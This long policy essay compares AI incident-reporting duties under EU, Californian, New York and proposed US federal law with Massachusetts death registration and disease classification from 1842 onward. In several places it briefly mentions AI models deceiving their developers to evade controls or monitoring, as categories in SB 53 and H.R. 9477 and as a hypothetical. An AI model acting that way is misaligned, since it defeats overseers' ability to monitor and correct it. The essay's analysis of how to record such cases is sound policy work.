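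Article 73's duty to report incidents is formally in force, but it probably has nothing to apply to, because no system is yet high-risk in the legal sense. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. It did not postpone Article 73 itself, which falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. National authorities received their enforcement powers on the same day, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons nevertheless counts incident reporting among the delayed rules.

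Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly, and new copies of an unchanged model are also exempt. Older systems used by public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Death registration in Massachusetts, by contrast, also covered people born before 1842.

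### The duty on general-purpose models

The chapter containing Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, although the article on fines for these providers did not apply for another year. Article 55 requires companies to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. To address the fear of lawsuits, the Commission's reporting template for these models includes a statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance has limited value, since a plaintiff's lawyer may not need an admission if the report contains the facts.

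"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets specific deadlines. Signatories promise a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and 15 days of other serious harm. Their reports should also include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, which makes them closer to the cause-of-death section of a death certificate than anything required by other AI reporting rules. However, each company writes the analysis in its own words, and the code has no classification for sorting those analyses into causes that can be counted.

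China's rules on generative AI, from August 2023, instead require providers to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems, according to Wei and Heim. The duty to report to the government is broad in that a single illegal answer can trigger it, but it covers the content of a model's output, not the harm that results.

### American state laws and the crash order

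California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law names four kinds of critical incident:

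- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

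A catastrophe here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The form collects the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model, but not a coded cause. Members of the public can also send reports. The law exempts the reports from California's public records act, and the office must produce an anonymised summary every year from January 2027.

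New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers the largest developers, who will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. When it was still a bill, Wei and Heim noted that it left out violations of rights. A chatbot that discriminates against tenants would therefore fall outside both state laws, although a landlord's use of it might break other laws.

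The American crash-reporting order is older and has a much lower threshold. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has required manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the June 2025 version, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and, for vehicles that drive themselves, many lesser crashes in a monthly batch. The form records circumstances such as the road, the weather and what the car hit, but not why the software failed. The regulator publishes the individual records, though companies can ask it to withhold some details, including their written account of the crash.

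### Two federal bills

Congress is considering two opposite models. H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would create no duty. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to run a voluntary programme with a national database of AI "flaws". A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, even without malicious intent or actual harm. The database entries would therefore be closer to hazards than to incidents. For example, if a researcher found that a chatbot could be persuaded to give bomb-making instructions, that would qualify even if nobody had used them.

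Under H.R. 9333, NIST would bring together companies, universities and civil society groups to consider definitions of nine terms, including "failure", "hazard", "incident" and "accident". It would also develop taxonomies that separate security flaws from safety flaws. For incidents, the bill provides only for the same kinds of groups to consider a voluntary process and judge whether it would be worth its cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years. Massachusetts required reports in 1842 and had a standard list of diseases five years later, while the bill would settle the terms first and leave any duty to report to a later Congress.

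The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0, but it must still pass the House and the Senate to become law. McGregor welcomes the bill's voluntary start and its attention to definitions, but expects a difficult political fight over terms and thresholds.

The other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), would make reporting mandatory. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced it in June 2026. According to PYMNTS, companies would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about dangerous incidents, such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight, and the department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, the penalty for failing to report would be up to $2 million per violation, and each further day would be a separate offence.

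Moran's bill also does more than most to address McGregor's liability problem. It would shield reports from public disclosure, and a company would not give up its legal protections by filing one. But without access to the reports, outsiders could not check how the government interpreted them. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists only one sponsor, so the bill's prospects look weaker than those of H.R. 9333.

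The laws and the more advanced of the two bills compare as follows.

| Law or bill | Who reports | What | To whom, and how fast | Coded cause | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authority or AI Office, in 2, 10 or 15 days | No | No publication required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | AI Office, without undue delay | No, but the code of practice asks for a written analysis | No publication required |
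| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, in 15 days | No | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Safety incidents | The state, in 72 hours | No | Yearly reports from a state office |
| US crash order | Vehicle makers and operators | Crashes with automation in use | Road safety regulator, in 5 days if serious | No | Individual crash records |
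| H.R. 9333 (bill) | Anyone, voluntarily | Flaws, perhaps incidents later | A national database, with no deadline | NIST would develop taxonomies | Still to be settled |

### What the duties have produced

Only the crash order has a substantial public record, with well over 500 reports in its first two years. Reports filed on time under the order can still mislead. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The regulator could catch the omission because there was video, but an AI company's account of what happened inside its own model would be much harder to check.

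The other duties have produced almost nothing that outsiders can count. Article 73 has no legally high-risk systems to cover, New York's law has not taken effect, and California's first summary is not due until 2027. Article 55 has been in force for more than a year, but there seems to be no public tally of the reports made under it. These laws mostly keep reports confidential, so the lack of published reports is weak evidence of whether companies comply.

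Evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that a narrow duty can still achieve a lot. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers acting under a legal duty submit about 90 percent of the reports in a central database of the US Food and Drug Administration. They also cite a study which found that American state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. This may be because companies became more careful once they could no longer hide a breach. The drop in complaints is better evidence of reduced harm than the small fall in surgical errors in New York's hospitals, and the laws achieved it without a shared classification or a national register.

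The same study shows how much a narrow duty depends on its wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, on the reasonable assumption that a thief could not read it. Companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief also took the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. Car manufacturers have also exploited vague rules. One told the regulator that a problem did not affect safety, and later recalled cars for it.

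### What narrow duties leave out

Supporters of a broad register reply that the gravest events are too few to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while 82 percent caused none. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Wei and Heim infer that AI may follow a similar pattern, which is plausible but unproven. If it does, a law with California's thresholds would produce at most a handful of reports a year from each company, and often none. Similarly, a Massachusetts register confined to epidemics would have missed consumption, which killed people steadily every year.

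Voluntary channels could fill part of the gap, and Wei and Heim recommend them alongside any duty to report. But in a European poll, only 10 percent of consumers who reported a faulty product told a government agency, while 81 percent told the shop or service provider and 26 percent told the manufacturer. The companies closest to users would receive most reports of everyday AI harm, and the narrow laws don't require them to share those reports.

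A high threshold can be hard to apply. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies assessing seriousness uniformly as a key problem for Article 73. Two national authorities could disagree about whether a wrongly refused benefit is a violation of fundamental rights or an ordinary mistake. A rule that covered every wrongful refusal would avoid that disagreement but bring in far more reports.

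The other worry is that separate systems will become entrenched before anyone agrees on terms. This has happened in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements by 2023, some of them duplicates and hard to combine. AI law is at an earlier stage but already shows the same tendency. Suppose a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and the developer stops it before anyone is harmed. California may require a report, because its fourth category doesn't require an injury. Article 55 probably would not, because a serious incident in the EU involves actual harm. NIST's database might record the behaviour as a flaw. Nobody could add up the three sets of records to learn how often models deceive their developers.

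Some coordination is under way. The European Commission (2025) wrote in its draft guidance that monitoring under the AI Act should align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible", which would give EU reports some terms in common with those from other countries. But the OECD's framework has no list of causes, and neither American state law refers to it. McGregor's plan to start small and connect the databases later would be much safer if every narrow law already required the same few details, such as the date, the place, the system and its version, and the kind of harm. A company could supply these without explaining why its system failed, so it would face less legal risk than if it had to give a full account of the cause.

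## What the Massachusetts registration laws obtained, 1842 to 1849

Massachusetts passed three registration laws in seven years because the first two did not produce complete records. The share of deaths missing from the state's figures was about 29 percent under the first law, 46 percent in the early years of the second, and 13 percent in the first year of the third. All three laws imposed a duty to report deaths and a penalty for neglecting it, so something else must explain the differences.

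### How the 1842 act came about

The Massachusetts laws followed an English model. From July 1837, registrars throughout England and Wales recorded births, marriages and deaths and sent copies to a Registrar General in London. By the late 1840s, London's registrars copied out the week's records every Saturday evening, and the Registrar General published the results the following Tuesday. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Report of the Joint Special Committee* (1849), which Shattuck signed as chairman, says that news of the English system prompted the petitions for a similar one in Massachusetts.

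The American Academy of Arts and Sciences petitioned in February 1841 for records that would help doctors find the causes of disease and help courts settle inheritances. The Massachusetts Medical Society asked for stricter penalties for negligent town clerks. The American Statistical Association exchanged publications with its London counterpart. Shattuck wrote in *On the Vital Statistics of Boston* that he had studied the European systems and prepared one suited to American institutions, and that people had asked him to present it to the state legislatures.

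The legislative committee of February 1842, which had three medically trained members, proposed a much stronger law than the one that passed. Its bill made the town clerk responsible for finding out about births and deaths "upon due inquiry", however uncooperative the townspeople were, and required every town to appoint a superintendent of burials. The legislature amended the bill, postponed it indefinitely, and then passed a weaker version on 3 March. According to Gutman, legislators rejected the stronger bill because they disliked new spending and had a low opinion of doctors, and the many lawyers among them thought the existing records were nearly good enough for inheritance cases. Some also feared that a strict law would soon be repealed.

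The act required clerks to report each year only the births, marriages and deaths "which may come to their knowledge", and to name the disease and cause only "so far as they may be able" to learn them from physicians or others. A clerk who sent nothing risked a ten-dollar penalty, but one who had heard of only a few deaths could send a short list and still obey the law. The European Union's deadlines for reporting AI incidents have a similar weakness, since they run from the day the provider learns of the incident.

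### The first returns

By February 1843, 276 of the state's 311 towns and cities had sent in returns, but Gutman estimates that about 30 percent of the deaths and 70 percent of the births in the period were not registered. Outside Boston, 16.8 percent of the registered deaths had no stated cause.

The first year was a poor test of the law because clerks heard of it at the end of April 1842 and had to report in May on the twelve months that had just ended. The second year was a fairer test. The number of towns reporting no deaths fell from 37 to 17, but the estimated share of missing deaths stayed at about 29 percent because many towns sent incomplete returns.

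Some clerks went from house to house, or asked doctors and sextons (the officials who looked after graveyards) whom they had treated or buried. Others took the law literally. It required families to report deaths to the clerk, so these clerks put up a notice in the town hall, or had the law read out at a town meeting, and waited for families to come, but few did.

The clerks then asked the Secretary of State, John Bolles, to prosecute the families. Failing that, they wanted the authority to collect the information themselves and a payment of more than eight cents for each record. Bolles thought much of the fault lay with the clerks and wanted heavier penalties. Everyone involved had a legal duty and could blame someone else for neglecting theirs.

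### The 1844 act and Boston's missing deaths

Shattuck and Edward Jarvis, a doctor who belonged to both the Medical Society and the Statistical Association, petitioned for a better law in December 1843. The committee that considered the matter expected the legislature to be conservative, so its bill left out most of what Shattuck, Jarvis, Bolles and the clerks had recommended. The bill passed within two days.

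The new act required more details, such as the date and place of death and the names of the parents, which were mainly useful in inheritance cases. It also enlisted school committees, which already counted the children of school age, to collect births, and sextons to report their burials every month. Both were to receive five cents for each birth or burial. Clerks still faced a ten-dollar penalty, but school committees faced none.

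The share of births that went unregistered fell from 70 to 50 percent, partly through an unintended effect of the act. Many school committees refused to do the work, so some clerks did it instead and collected the committee's five cents as well as their own eight. Gutman concludes that the act sometimes worked because it finally gave clerks a reason to go out and ask about births.

Death registration, by contrast, became less complete. Sextons were sending returns in fewer than a quarter of the towns whose accounts Gutman examined, and the share of deaths missing from the state's figures rose to about 46 percent. The rise came entirely from Boston, whose clerk had stopped sending returns to the Secretary although the city still kept excellent records of its deaths. The law could do little about this, since the penalty was ten dollars and would have gone to the city of Boston.

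The share of deaths missing from the state's register had fallen to 36 percent by 1847–48. The 1849 report of the Massachusetts Legislature gives its own estimate for that year: 11,346 deaths registered outside Suffolk County (essentially Boston), 4,373 deaths in Suffolk, and "probably" 2,280 that nobody had registered. The total is almost exactly 18,000, or one in 50 of the population, so the committee may well have chosen a round total and worked back to the number of unregistered deaths. Still, its figures imply that 37 percent of deaths were missing from the state's register, very close to Gutman's much later estimate. About two thirds of the missing deaths occurred in Suffolk, and most of those were recorded in Boston's own books.

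### What changed in 1849

By 1849 Shattuck was a member of the legislature and the best-known statistician in Boston. Cholera was approaching from the south and the Mississippi Valley, and doctors believed that prompt death records would show where it was spreading. The legislature set up a special committee chaired by Shattuck. He read the clerks' letters to the Secretary and consulted doctors, officials and genealogists from Philadelphia to Boston.

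His committee's report lists eleven defects in the registration laws. The most important was that the laws divided the duty to collect information among several people, so that "no one feels its force sufficiently to secure its observance". Clerks had no legal right to question anyone, and their pay was too low. Fines went to the town, so a private citizen had nothing to gain by suing a negligent clerk.

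The act of May 1849 corrected some of these defects. It authorised and required town clerks to obtain the facts of births and deaths, and it let places with more than 10,000 inhabitants appoint a separate registrar. It also raised the penalties and the clerk's fee for a birth, which went from eight cents to twenty. The clerk's fee for a death fell from eight cents to five, while the sexton's rose from five to ten.

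The share of missing deaths fell from 36 percent to 13 percent in the first year, and the share of missing births from 50 percent to less than 20. These figures overstate how much the law improved registration, because its main effect on death reporting was to get Boston to send the state records the city already had. Boston used its new power to appoint a registrar, who resumed sending the city's deaths to the state. Suffolk's 4,373 deaths were about 24 percent of the committee's estimated total for 1847–48, enough to account for the whole 23-point fall in missing deaths.

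The improvement in birth registration came more from new work. Boston's registrar hired the staff of the Boston Directory, a published list of residents, to ask about births around the city. The city reported 19 births in the first year of registration and 4,886 in 1849.

| Period | Deaths missing from the state's figures | Births missing | Registered deaths outside Boston with no stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
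| 1841–43 | about 29% | about 70% in the first year | 16.8%, then 12.9% |
| 1843–46 | about 46% | about 50% | 14.2%, 6.5%, then 5.0% |
| 1846–48 | about 36% | about 50% | 4.6%, then 11.1% |
| 1849 | about 13% | under 20% | 6.1% |
| 1851 | no separate estimate | no separate estimate | 3.7% |

Outside Boston, the share of registered deaths with no stated cause had already fallen to 4.6 percent by 1846–47, well before the 1849 act. The next year it rose to 11.1 percent, and the number of towns sending neither births nor deaths rose from 16 to 28. Gutman doesn't explain the relapse, but the two increases together suggest that clerks had become careless in general. The improvement in stated causes under the 1849 act was therefore mostly a return to the earlier level. Even a stated cause could be nearly worthless, since clerks accepted "teething" and "old age".

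The published totals were hard to interpret. Registered deaths outside Boston rose from 11,236 in 1847–48 to 15,157 in 1849, then fell to 12,806 in 1850. The new law and the feared cholera both came in 1849. According to Gutman, readers complained that they could not tell from the state's reports whether such changes were due to an epidemic or to better registration.

### Burial as a checkpoint

Boston's first return, for 1841–42, contained about 80 percent of the city's deaths but fewer than one in 200 of its births, though the clerk and the law were the same for both. New Ashford, a village with less than 0.4 percent of Boston's population, reported seven births, while Boston reported 19.

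Gutman attributes the cities' good death records mainly to their control of burials. Since 1822 Boston had required people to register a death before the burial. A superintendent attended burials in the public grounds, and burials in churchyards and private cemeteries needed his permission. He also sent regular lists of burials to the clerk. Families had to bury their dead, so they couldn't easily avoid registration. A birth required no such permission, so parents had little reason to see an official.

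France already required a public officer to attend after a death and issue a certificate before the burial, which also gave the authorities a chance to notice a murder.

In *Letter to the secretary of state*, Shattuck proposed that the whole state control burials in this way. Under the plan, as Gutman summarises it, each town would give appointed sextons and superintendents the sole right to supervise burials. Nobody could bury a body until the town clerk had received a certificate of the cause of death from the attending doctor. The plan had almost nothing about penalties, because Shattuck saw that no town official would prosecute his neighbours.

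He was largely right about prosecutions. No Secretary of State asked for a town to be prosecuted until 1869, 27 years after the first act, when Charlton failed to report its births. But by 1849 Shattuck had come to want penalties as well. His committee's bill would have fined anyone but an official undertaker up to twenty dollars for burying a body. It would also have fined negligent clerks between twenty and a hundred dollars, with half going to whoever sued them.

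The legislature struck out the control of burials. Shattuck introduced a separate bill to license undertakers, which also failed. Many farming families still expected to bury their dead on their own land, and legislators did not want to offend them. When the state asked Shattuck to write the clerks' instruction booklet, he used it to urge towns to appoint undertakers under their existing public health powers.

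About 15 percent of deaths were still unregistered in 1850, and many of these had bypassed any official check. Farm burials often went unrecorded. If a family took a body to another town for burial, each town's clerk might assume that the other would record the death. Such burials were not rare. In Milton, whose clerks kept careful registers, 22 of the 56 people who died in 1865 were buried elsewhere. Coroners investigated violent deaths but had no duty to report them to the state. Sextons and undertakers reported deaths in only about half of the state's communities.

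A law of 1859 required registration before burial throughout the state, but only "when practicable", and the legislature didn't remove that exception until 1878. Registration was already nearly complete by 1869, with no more than 3 or 4 percent of deaths missing, so a strict statewide rule can't explain most of the improvement. Gutman found no clear effect from any single law of the 1850s or 1860s, and thinks the gain may have come from their combined effect or from the 1849 act slowly taking effect. Local controls on burial had also spread, since new cities adopted Boston's rule and every town had to have a supervised burial ground from 1855. In smaller places, much of the improvement must be due to clerks who went round asking about deaths.

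### Doctors and the Board of Health

Once most deaths were in the register, the reformers turned to the causes of death. The Medical Society and the Statistical Association blamed the Secretary of State's office because ordinary clerks there compiled the returns and wrote the reports. They repeatedly petitioned for a medical department to take over the work. The legislature refused, partly because it didn't want to give doctors authority over town clerks.

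From 1860, Massachusetts required a doctor to certify the cause of death if the clerk asked within fifteen days, but the rule had little effect. Gutman describes an 1876 inquiry which found that doctors in many towns had never received a request. Other doctors refused to write certificates because they got no fee.

The 1878 law barred clerks from permitting a burial without a doctor's certificate if a doctor had attended the final illness. Outside Boston, deaths from unknown causes fell from 3.0 percent of the total in 1877 to 1.8 percent in 1880, and the share attributed to cancer rose from 1.8 percent to 2.5 percent. Gutman takes this as a sign of more medical certificates, since laymen seldom named cancer as a cause. The requirement improved the quality of the records at a time when few deaths were still going unrecorded.

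It also made work for undertakers, who now had to visit the doctor, the local board of health and the town clerk within a few days. Fewer than one community in ten had an office where the clerk could regularly be found. Boston's undertakers organised their colleagues across the state to petition for a simpler procedure, but the legislature did not let boards of health issue the burial permits themselves until 1888.

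The State Board of Health, founded in 1869, never gained control of registration in this period, but it made the records much more useful. One of its first acts was to ask the twenty largest towns and cities for weekly lists of deaths and causes, which it published in a Boston newspaper. No law required these returns, but all twenty agreed to send them, and more than a hundred places were taking part by 1883. The original twenty already controlled burials, so their clerks only had to copy information they had. Voluntary reporting can work well when reporters mainly have to forward an existing record.

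The modern system retains most of these parts. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 11* requires the undertaker to obtain the doctor's certificate, add the facts about the deceased and return it to the local board of health. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 17B* requires town clerks to send death records to the state every month, or to certify that there were none. According to the Massachusetts Archives, a 1976 act moved the state's vital records to the Department of Public Health, the kind of medical department the doctors had wanted.

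### Counterparts for AI incidents

AI laws already specify who must report incidents, usually the company that developed the system. That is clearer than the 1844 arrangement, which divided the work among clerks, sextons and school committees. But the company fears lawsuits, which town clerks never did, and a hospital or employer using the software may, like the sexton, see the harm first.

The clerks' right to make inquiries has a weaker counterpart in AI incident reporting. Like a clerk in 1842, the editors of the AI Incident Database record what they learn about but cannot compel anyone to answer questions. Regulators can demand more from companies, but someone must first give them a reason to ask.

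Massachusetts paid for each death record. Gutman doubts that this led to much fraud, because each record named a dead person whom a clerk could check. Hardly anyone is paid to report an AI incident, and a fee for each report would be riskier, since one person with a chatbot could produce hundreds of plausible complaints in an afternoon. Paying a hospital or a consumer organisation to investigate complaints would probably be safer.

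A new reporting requirement can also weaken an existing source of records. In 1865 Massachusetts required doctors and midwives to report births, and some clerks, including Salem's, stopped their house-to-house inquiries because they expected the new reports to cover everything. The legislature repealed the law the next year. If researchers stop searching the press once companies have to report, the public record of AI harms could similarly become less complete.

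AI has several central offices, but none has the complete view that the Secretary of State was supposed to have. Boston's missing returns suggest an inexpensive first step, which is to require AI companies to send a regulator the totals, by product and type of harm, of the user complaints and bug reports they already collect. Regulators could also require a certificate of no serious incidents, modeled on the certificate of no deaths, to help them tell a company that had none from one that had failed to report them.

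The checkpoint is the hardest part to reproduce. A lender that wrongly refuses a loan sends the applicant a letter, and it doesn't need an official's permission to do so. Some AI harms do go through an office. A pedestrian's death is referred to a medical examiner, and damage to a driverless taxi may lead to an insurance claim. A regulator could keep the taxi off the road until its operator had registered the crash. A medical examiner would be less help with a suicide that followed months of conversation with a chatbot, unless the form included a question about chatbots and someone had looked at the person's phone.

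The closest equivalent to a burial permit in current AI law is the EU rule that a provider must inform the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later study of an incident's causes. As in Boston, registration must come before disposal of the evidence. But an AI company can usually change its own model without asking anyone, whereas Boston had a superintendent at the burial ground.

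## Whether standard terms need known and stable causes

Boston's superintendent of burials could make sure that a death was registered, but someone still had to name the cause, and nobody in the 1840s knew what caused typhoid, cholera or consumption. People who investigate AI failures often don't know the causes either, and some researchers think AI is the harder case. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared three public databases and argued that AI failures, at least so far, tend to depend on the particular system and its setting. Air accident investigators can often trace several crashes to a faulty part that many aircraft share, but a program that ranks job applicants and one that steers a taxi may have no part in common. A standard list of causes for AI failures could therefore be too long or too vague to use.

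The objection that standard terms need known and stable causes mixes two difficulties. An engineer may not know why a system failed, and even a correct explanation may stop applying once the company replaces the system. Doctors have long named conditions they could not explain, but diseases seldom change as fast as software.

### A list of diseases before germ theory

American doctors held a National Medical Convention in New York in May 1846 and met again in Philadelphia a year later, when they founded the American Medical Association. For the convention, a committee of six prepared a list of diseases that the whole country could use to register deaths. Shattuck, the only member who was not a doctor, served with Edward Jarvis, who had petitioned with him for a better registration law.

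The committee began an alphabetical list of every cause of death, in the words people had used, from 27 years of records from Charleston, Baltimore, Philadelphia, New York and Boston and five years of returns from the smaller Massachusetts towns. The entries under A and B include "bedridden", "bilious affection", "bite of a spider" and "amputation", beside which the committee wrote "Of what part? or for what disease?" Towns often used different names for the same disease, so nobody could safely compare their totals.

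The committee's rules for naming a cause of death were practical:

- A name should mean the same thing at all times and in all places.
- A familiar word is better than a learned one, so "croup" is better than "cynanche trachealis".
- "Fits", "decline" and "sudden death" are not enough. The doctor should write what kind of fits, or what the person was declining from.
- If several diseases contributed, the doctor should list them in order of appearance and give the duration of each.
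- For a violent death, the entry should describe the injury and say whether it came about by accident or design. "Killed on rail-road" is one of the examples.

Another rule, which bears directly on AI, let a doctor add what had caused the disease, as in tetanus from a wound in the hand, only if the cause was "distinctly ascertained". This kept the disease separate from its explanation, so a doctor who blamed cholera on foul air and one who blamed it on drinking water would both write "cholera", and a clerk could count the two deaths together.

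Records of that kind were enough to find a source of infection, as long as doctors could recognise the disease in a patient. They did not have to agree on where it came from. In 1854 John Snow, a London doctor, obtained the addresses of people whose deaths the registrars had put down to cholera, and found out which company supplied water to each house. Customers of one company, which drew its water from a sewage-polluted stretch of the Thames, suffered 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses, compared with 37 among customers of a rival that drew from farther upstream. Most doctors still rejected Snow's explanation, and Robert Koch did not identify the bacterium as the cause until the 1880s.

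The committee took its classes, with some changes, from William Farr, the statistician at England's General Register Office. Its 107 names fall into twelve classes. The first contains epidemic, endemic or contagious diseases, such as cholera and smallpox, which Farr called "zymotic". The next contains diseases with no fixed place in the body, including cancer and dropsy (swelling from retained fluid). Eight classes are based on parts of the body, from the nervous system to the skin, and the last two are old age and external causes.

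This scheme sorts some diseases by how they spread, others by where in the body they occur, and some deaths only by the age of the deceased. It is untidy, but a doctor could observe most of these things without a theory of disease. Where two principles conflicted, the committee chose whichever seemed more useful. For example, the committee considered puerperal fever highly contagious but put it under childbirth because it occurred only in connection with childbirth.

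The committee also kept terms it disapproved of. It included "infantile diseases" not because the term was "liked" but because so many returns used it. It expected fewer deaths to be recorded under that heading, and under "inflammation" and "sudden death", as diagnosis improved. "Teething" and "old age", which Massachusetts clerks already accepted, also had their own numbers. Without such entries, a clerk who had only a vague term would have had to leave the death out or invent a precise cause.

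The accompanying form had separate lines for a primary and a secondary disease. In the committee's example, Mary E. Brown died after 21 days of measles and 7 days of pneumonia. Measles is the primary disease because it came first, and a modern coder would call it the underlying cause.

The list's one serious gap was that it included typhus but not typhoid fever, although William Gerhard, a Philadelphia doctor, had published the differences between them ten years earlier. A death from typhoid would probably have been recorded as typhus, which lice spread. Anyone who searched the figures for signs of bad drinking water, a common source of typhoid, would have counted typhus deaths as well. Standard terms don't require known causes, but people must be able to tell one condition from another.

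### How the terms aged

Massachusetts adopted a lasting classification of causes of death in 1855, copied almost unchanged from England's. Samuel Abbott, the doctor who was secretary of the State Board of Health, reviewed its faults before the Massachusetts Medical Society in June 1892. He thought medical progress would always require changes, so in *The Necessity of a Revision of the Classification and Nomenclature* he did not ask for a permanent list. He wanted the profession to agree on each change.

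Some faults were easy to correct. Tuberculosis, the deadliest disease in the state, was classed as "constitutional" because doctors fifty years earlier had believed it was. Koch had since shown that a bacterium causes it, so Abbott wanted it moved to the infectious diseases. A statistician could correct decades of tables by moving one line, because doctors had kept using the name for much the same illness even after they changed their minds about its cause.

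Diphtheria was a harder problem. The word does not appear in the state's returns until 1858, but Abbott pointed out that ancient Greek doctors had described the disease, so people must have died of it earlier under other names. Because the 1847 list treated "putrid sore throat" as scarlet fever, some diphtheria deaths were probably counted as scarlet fever, and others may have been counted as croup. Nobody can separate them now unless the original entries gave more than the name of the disease.

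Better diagnosis could also make a disease appear to become much more common. Recorded deaths from kidney disease rose from 18 in 1850 to 1,273 in 1890, more than a thirtyfold increase even after allowing for population growth. Abbott attributed the rise to better medical education and more accurate diagnosis. Recorded deaths from heart disease rose from 352 to 3,417, or nearly fivefold relative to population. Abbott attributed this rise partly to doctors naming the heart disease behind what they would once have recorded as "dropsy", a symptom, which made the figures more accurate. But he also attributed it to many doctors writing "heart failure" for patients with nothing wrong with their hearts, which made the figures less accurate.

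Terms on an official list could still be imprecise. "Cephalitis" had come to cover any brain disease that fitted nowhere else, and it accounted for more than 6,000 deaths in five years, over 2 percent of the total. Still, the share of deaths from unknown or ill-defined causes fell from 5.7 percent in 1868 to 1.2 percent in 1890. Abbott wanted a medical officer in each district who could send a poor certificate back to the doctor. Officials in England already sent several thousand such queries a year.

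An AI register could produce the same false epidemics. If investigators got much better at detecting models that mislead the people who monitor them, recorded cases might rise from 18 to 1,273 even though the models behaved exactly as before. If the register also recorded how investigators had established each cause, readers could at least suspect that better detection explained the rise.

### Revising a list without losing the past

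Statisticians soon built revision into the system. In 1893 the International Statistical Institute adopted a list of causes of death by Jacques Bertillon, head of the city of Paris's statistical office. In 1898 the American Public Health Association recommended the list to Canada, Mexico and the United States, and proposed revising it every ten years. An international conference in Paris made the first revision in 1900. The World Health Organization (WHO) took over with the sixth revision in 1948, and the list became the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The eleventh revision took effect in 2022, about three decades after WHO's member states had approved the tenth.

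WHO can also add terms between revisions. Early in 2020 it gave COVID-19 two codes in the tenth revision, U07.1 for cases confirmed by a laboratory test and U07.2 for cases diagnosed by a doctor without that confirmation. Countries could therefore count suspected deaths separately from confirmed ones. A separate code would also suit AI failures whose cause is probable but unproven.

Most death certificates mention more than one condition, so a fixed list is not enough, and coders also follow rules to pick the underlying cause. They normally take the last condition in the doctor's sequence, provided it could have led to all the others. If the sequence makes no medical sense, other rules apply. Under one of them, the coder looks past a condition that is obviously the consequence of something else on the certificate. For example, if a doctor gives only pneumonia as the cause but notes advanced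 Parkinson's disease elsewhere on the form, the coder may count the death under Parkinson's.

A change in these rules can move thousands of deaths from one cause to another. To measure the effect, statisticians code the same set of death certificates under both the old and new revisions. The comparability ratio is the number of deaths assigned to a cause under the new revision divided by the number under the old one.

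The United States switched from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999. The tenth allowed coders to treat pneumonia as the consequence of another condition far more often. The National Center for Health Statistics had recoded a large sample of deaths from 1996, and found a ratio of 0.6982 for influenza and pneumonia, so 1,000 deaths under the old rules became about 698 under the new ones. The published totals were 91,871 deaths in 1998 and 63,730 in 1999, an apparent fall of 31 percent. The 1998 figure has to come down before anyone can compare the two:

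91,871 × 0.6982 ≈ 64,144

On the new basis, deaths fell from about 64,144 to 63,730, or by less than 1 percent. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the coding rules.

The method has a limit that matters for AI. The ratio corrects for changes in the list and the rules but not for changes in what doctors know, because both codings start from the same certificates. If someone had coded the Massachusetts certificates of 1850 by a later list, the number of kidney deaths would have stayed low, because the doctors had not written "kidney" on them. The method also requires the original wording, so a register that stores only codes cannot recode its old records.

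### Names for the causes of AI failures

Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF), one of the AI Incident Database's sets of labels, to assign technical causes to AI failures using only public reports. Their method, described in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, starts with what is known and moves to what an expert can infer.

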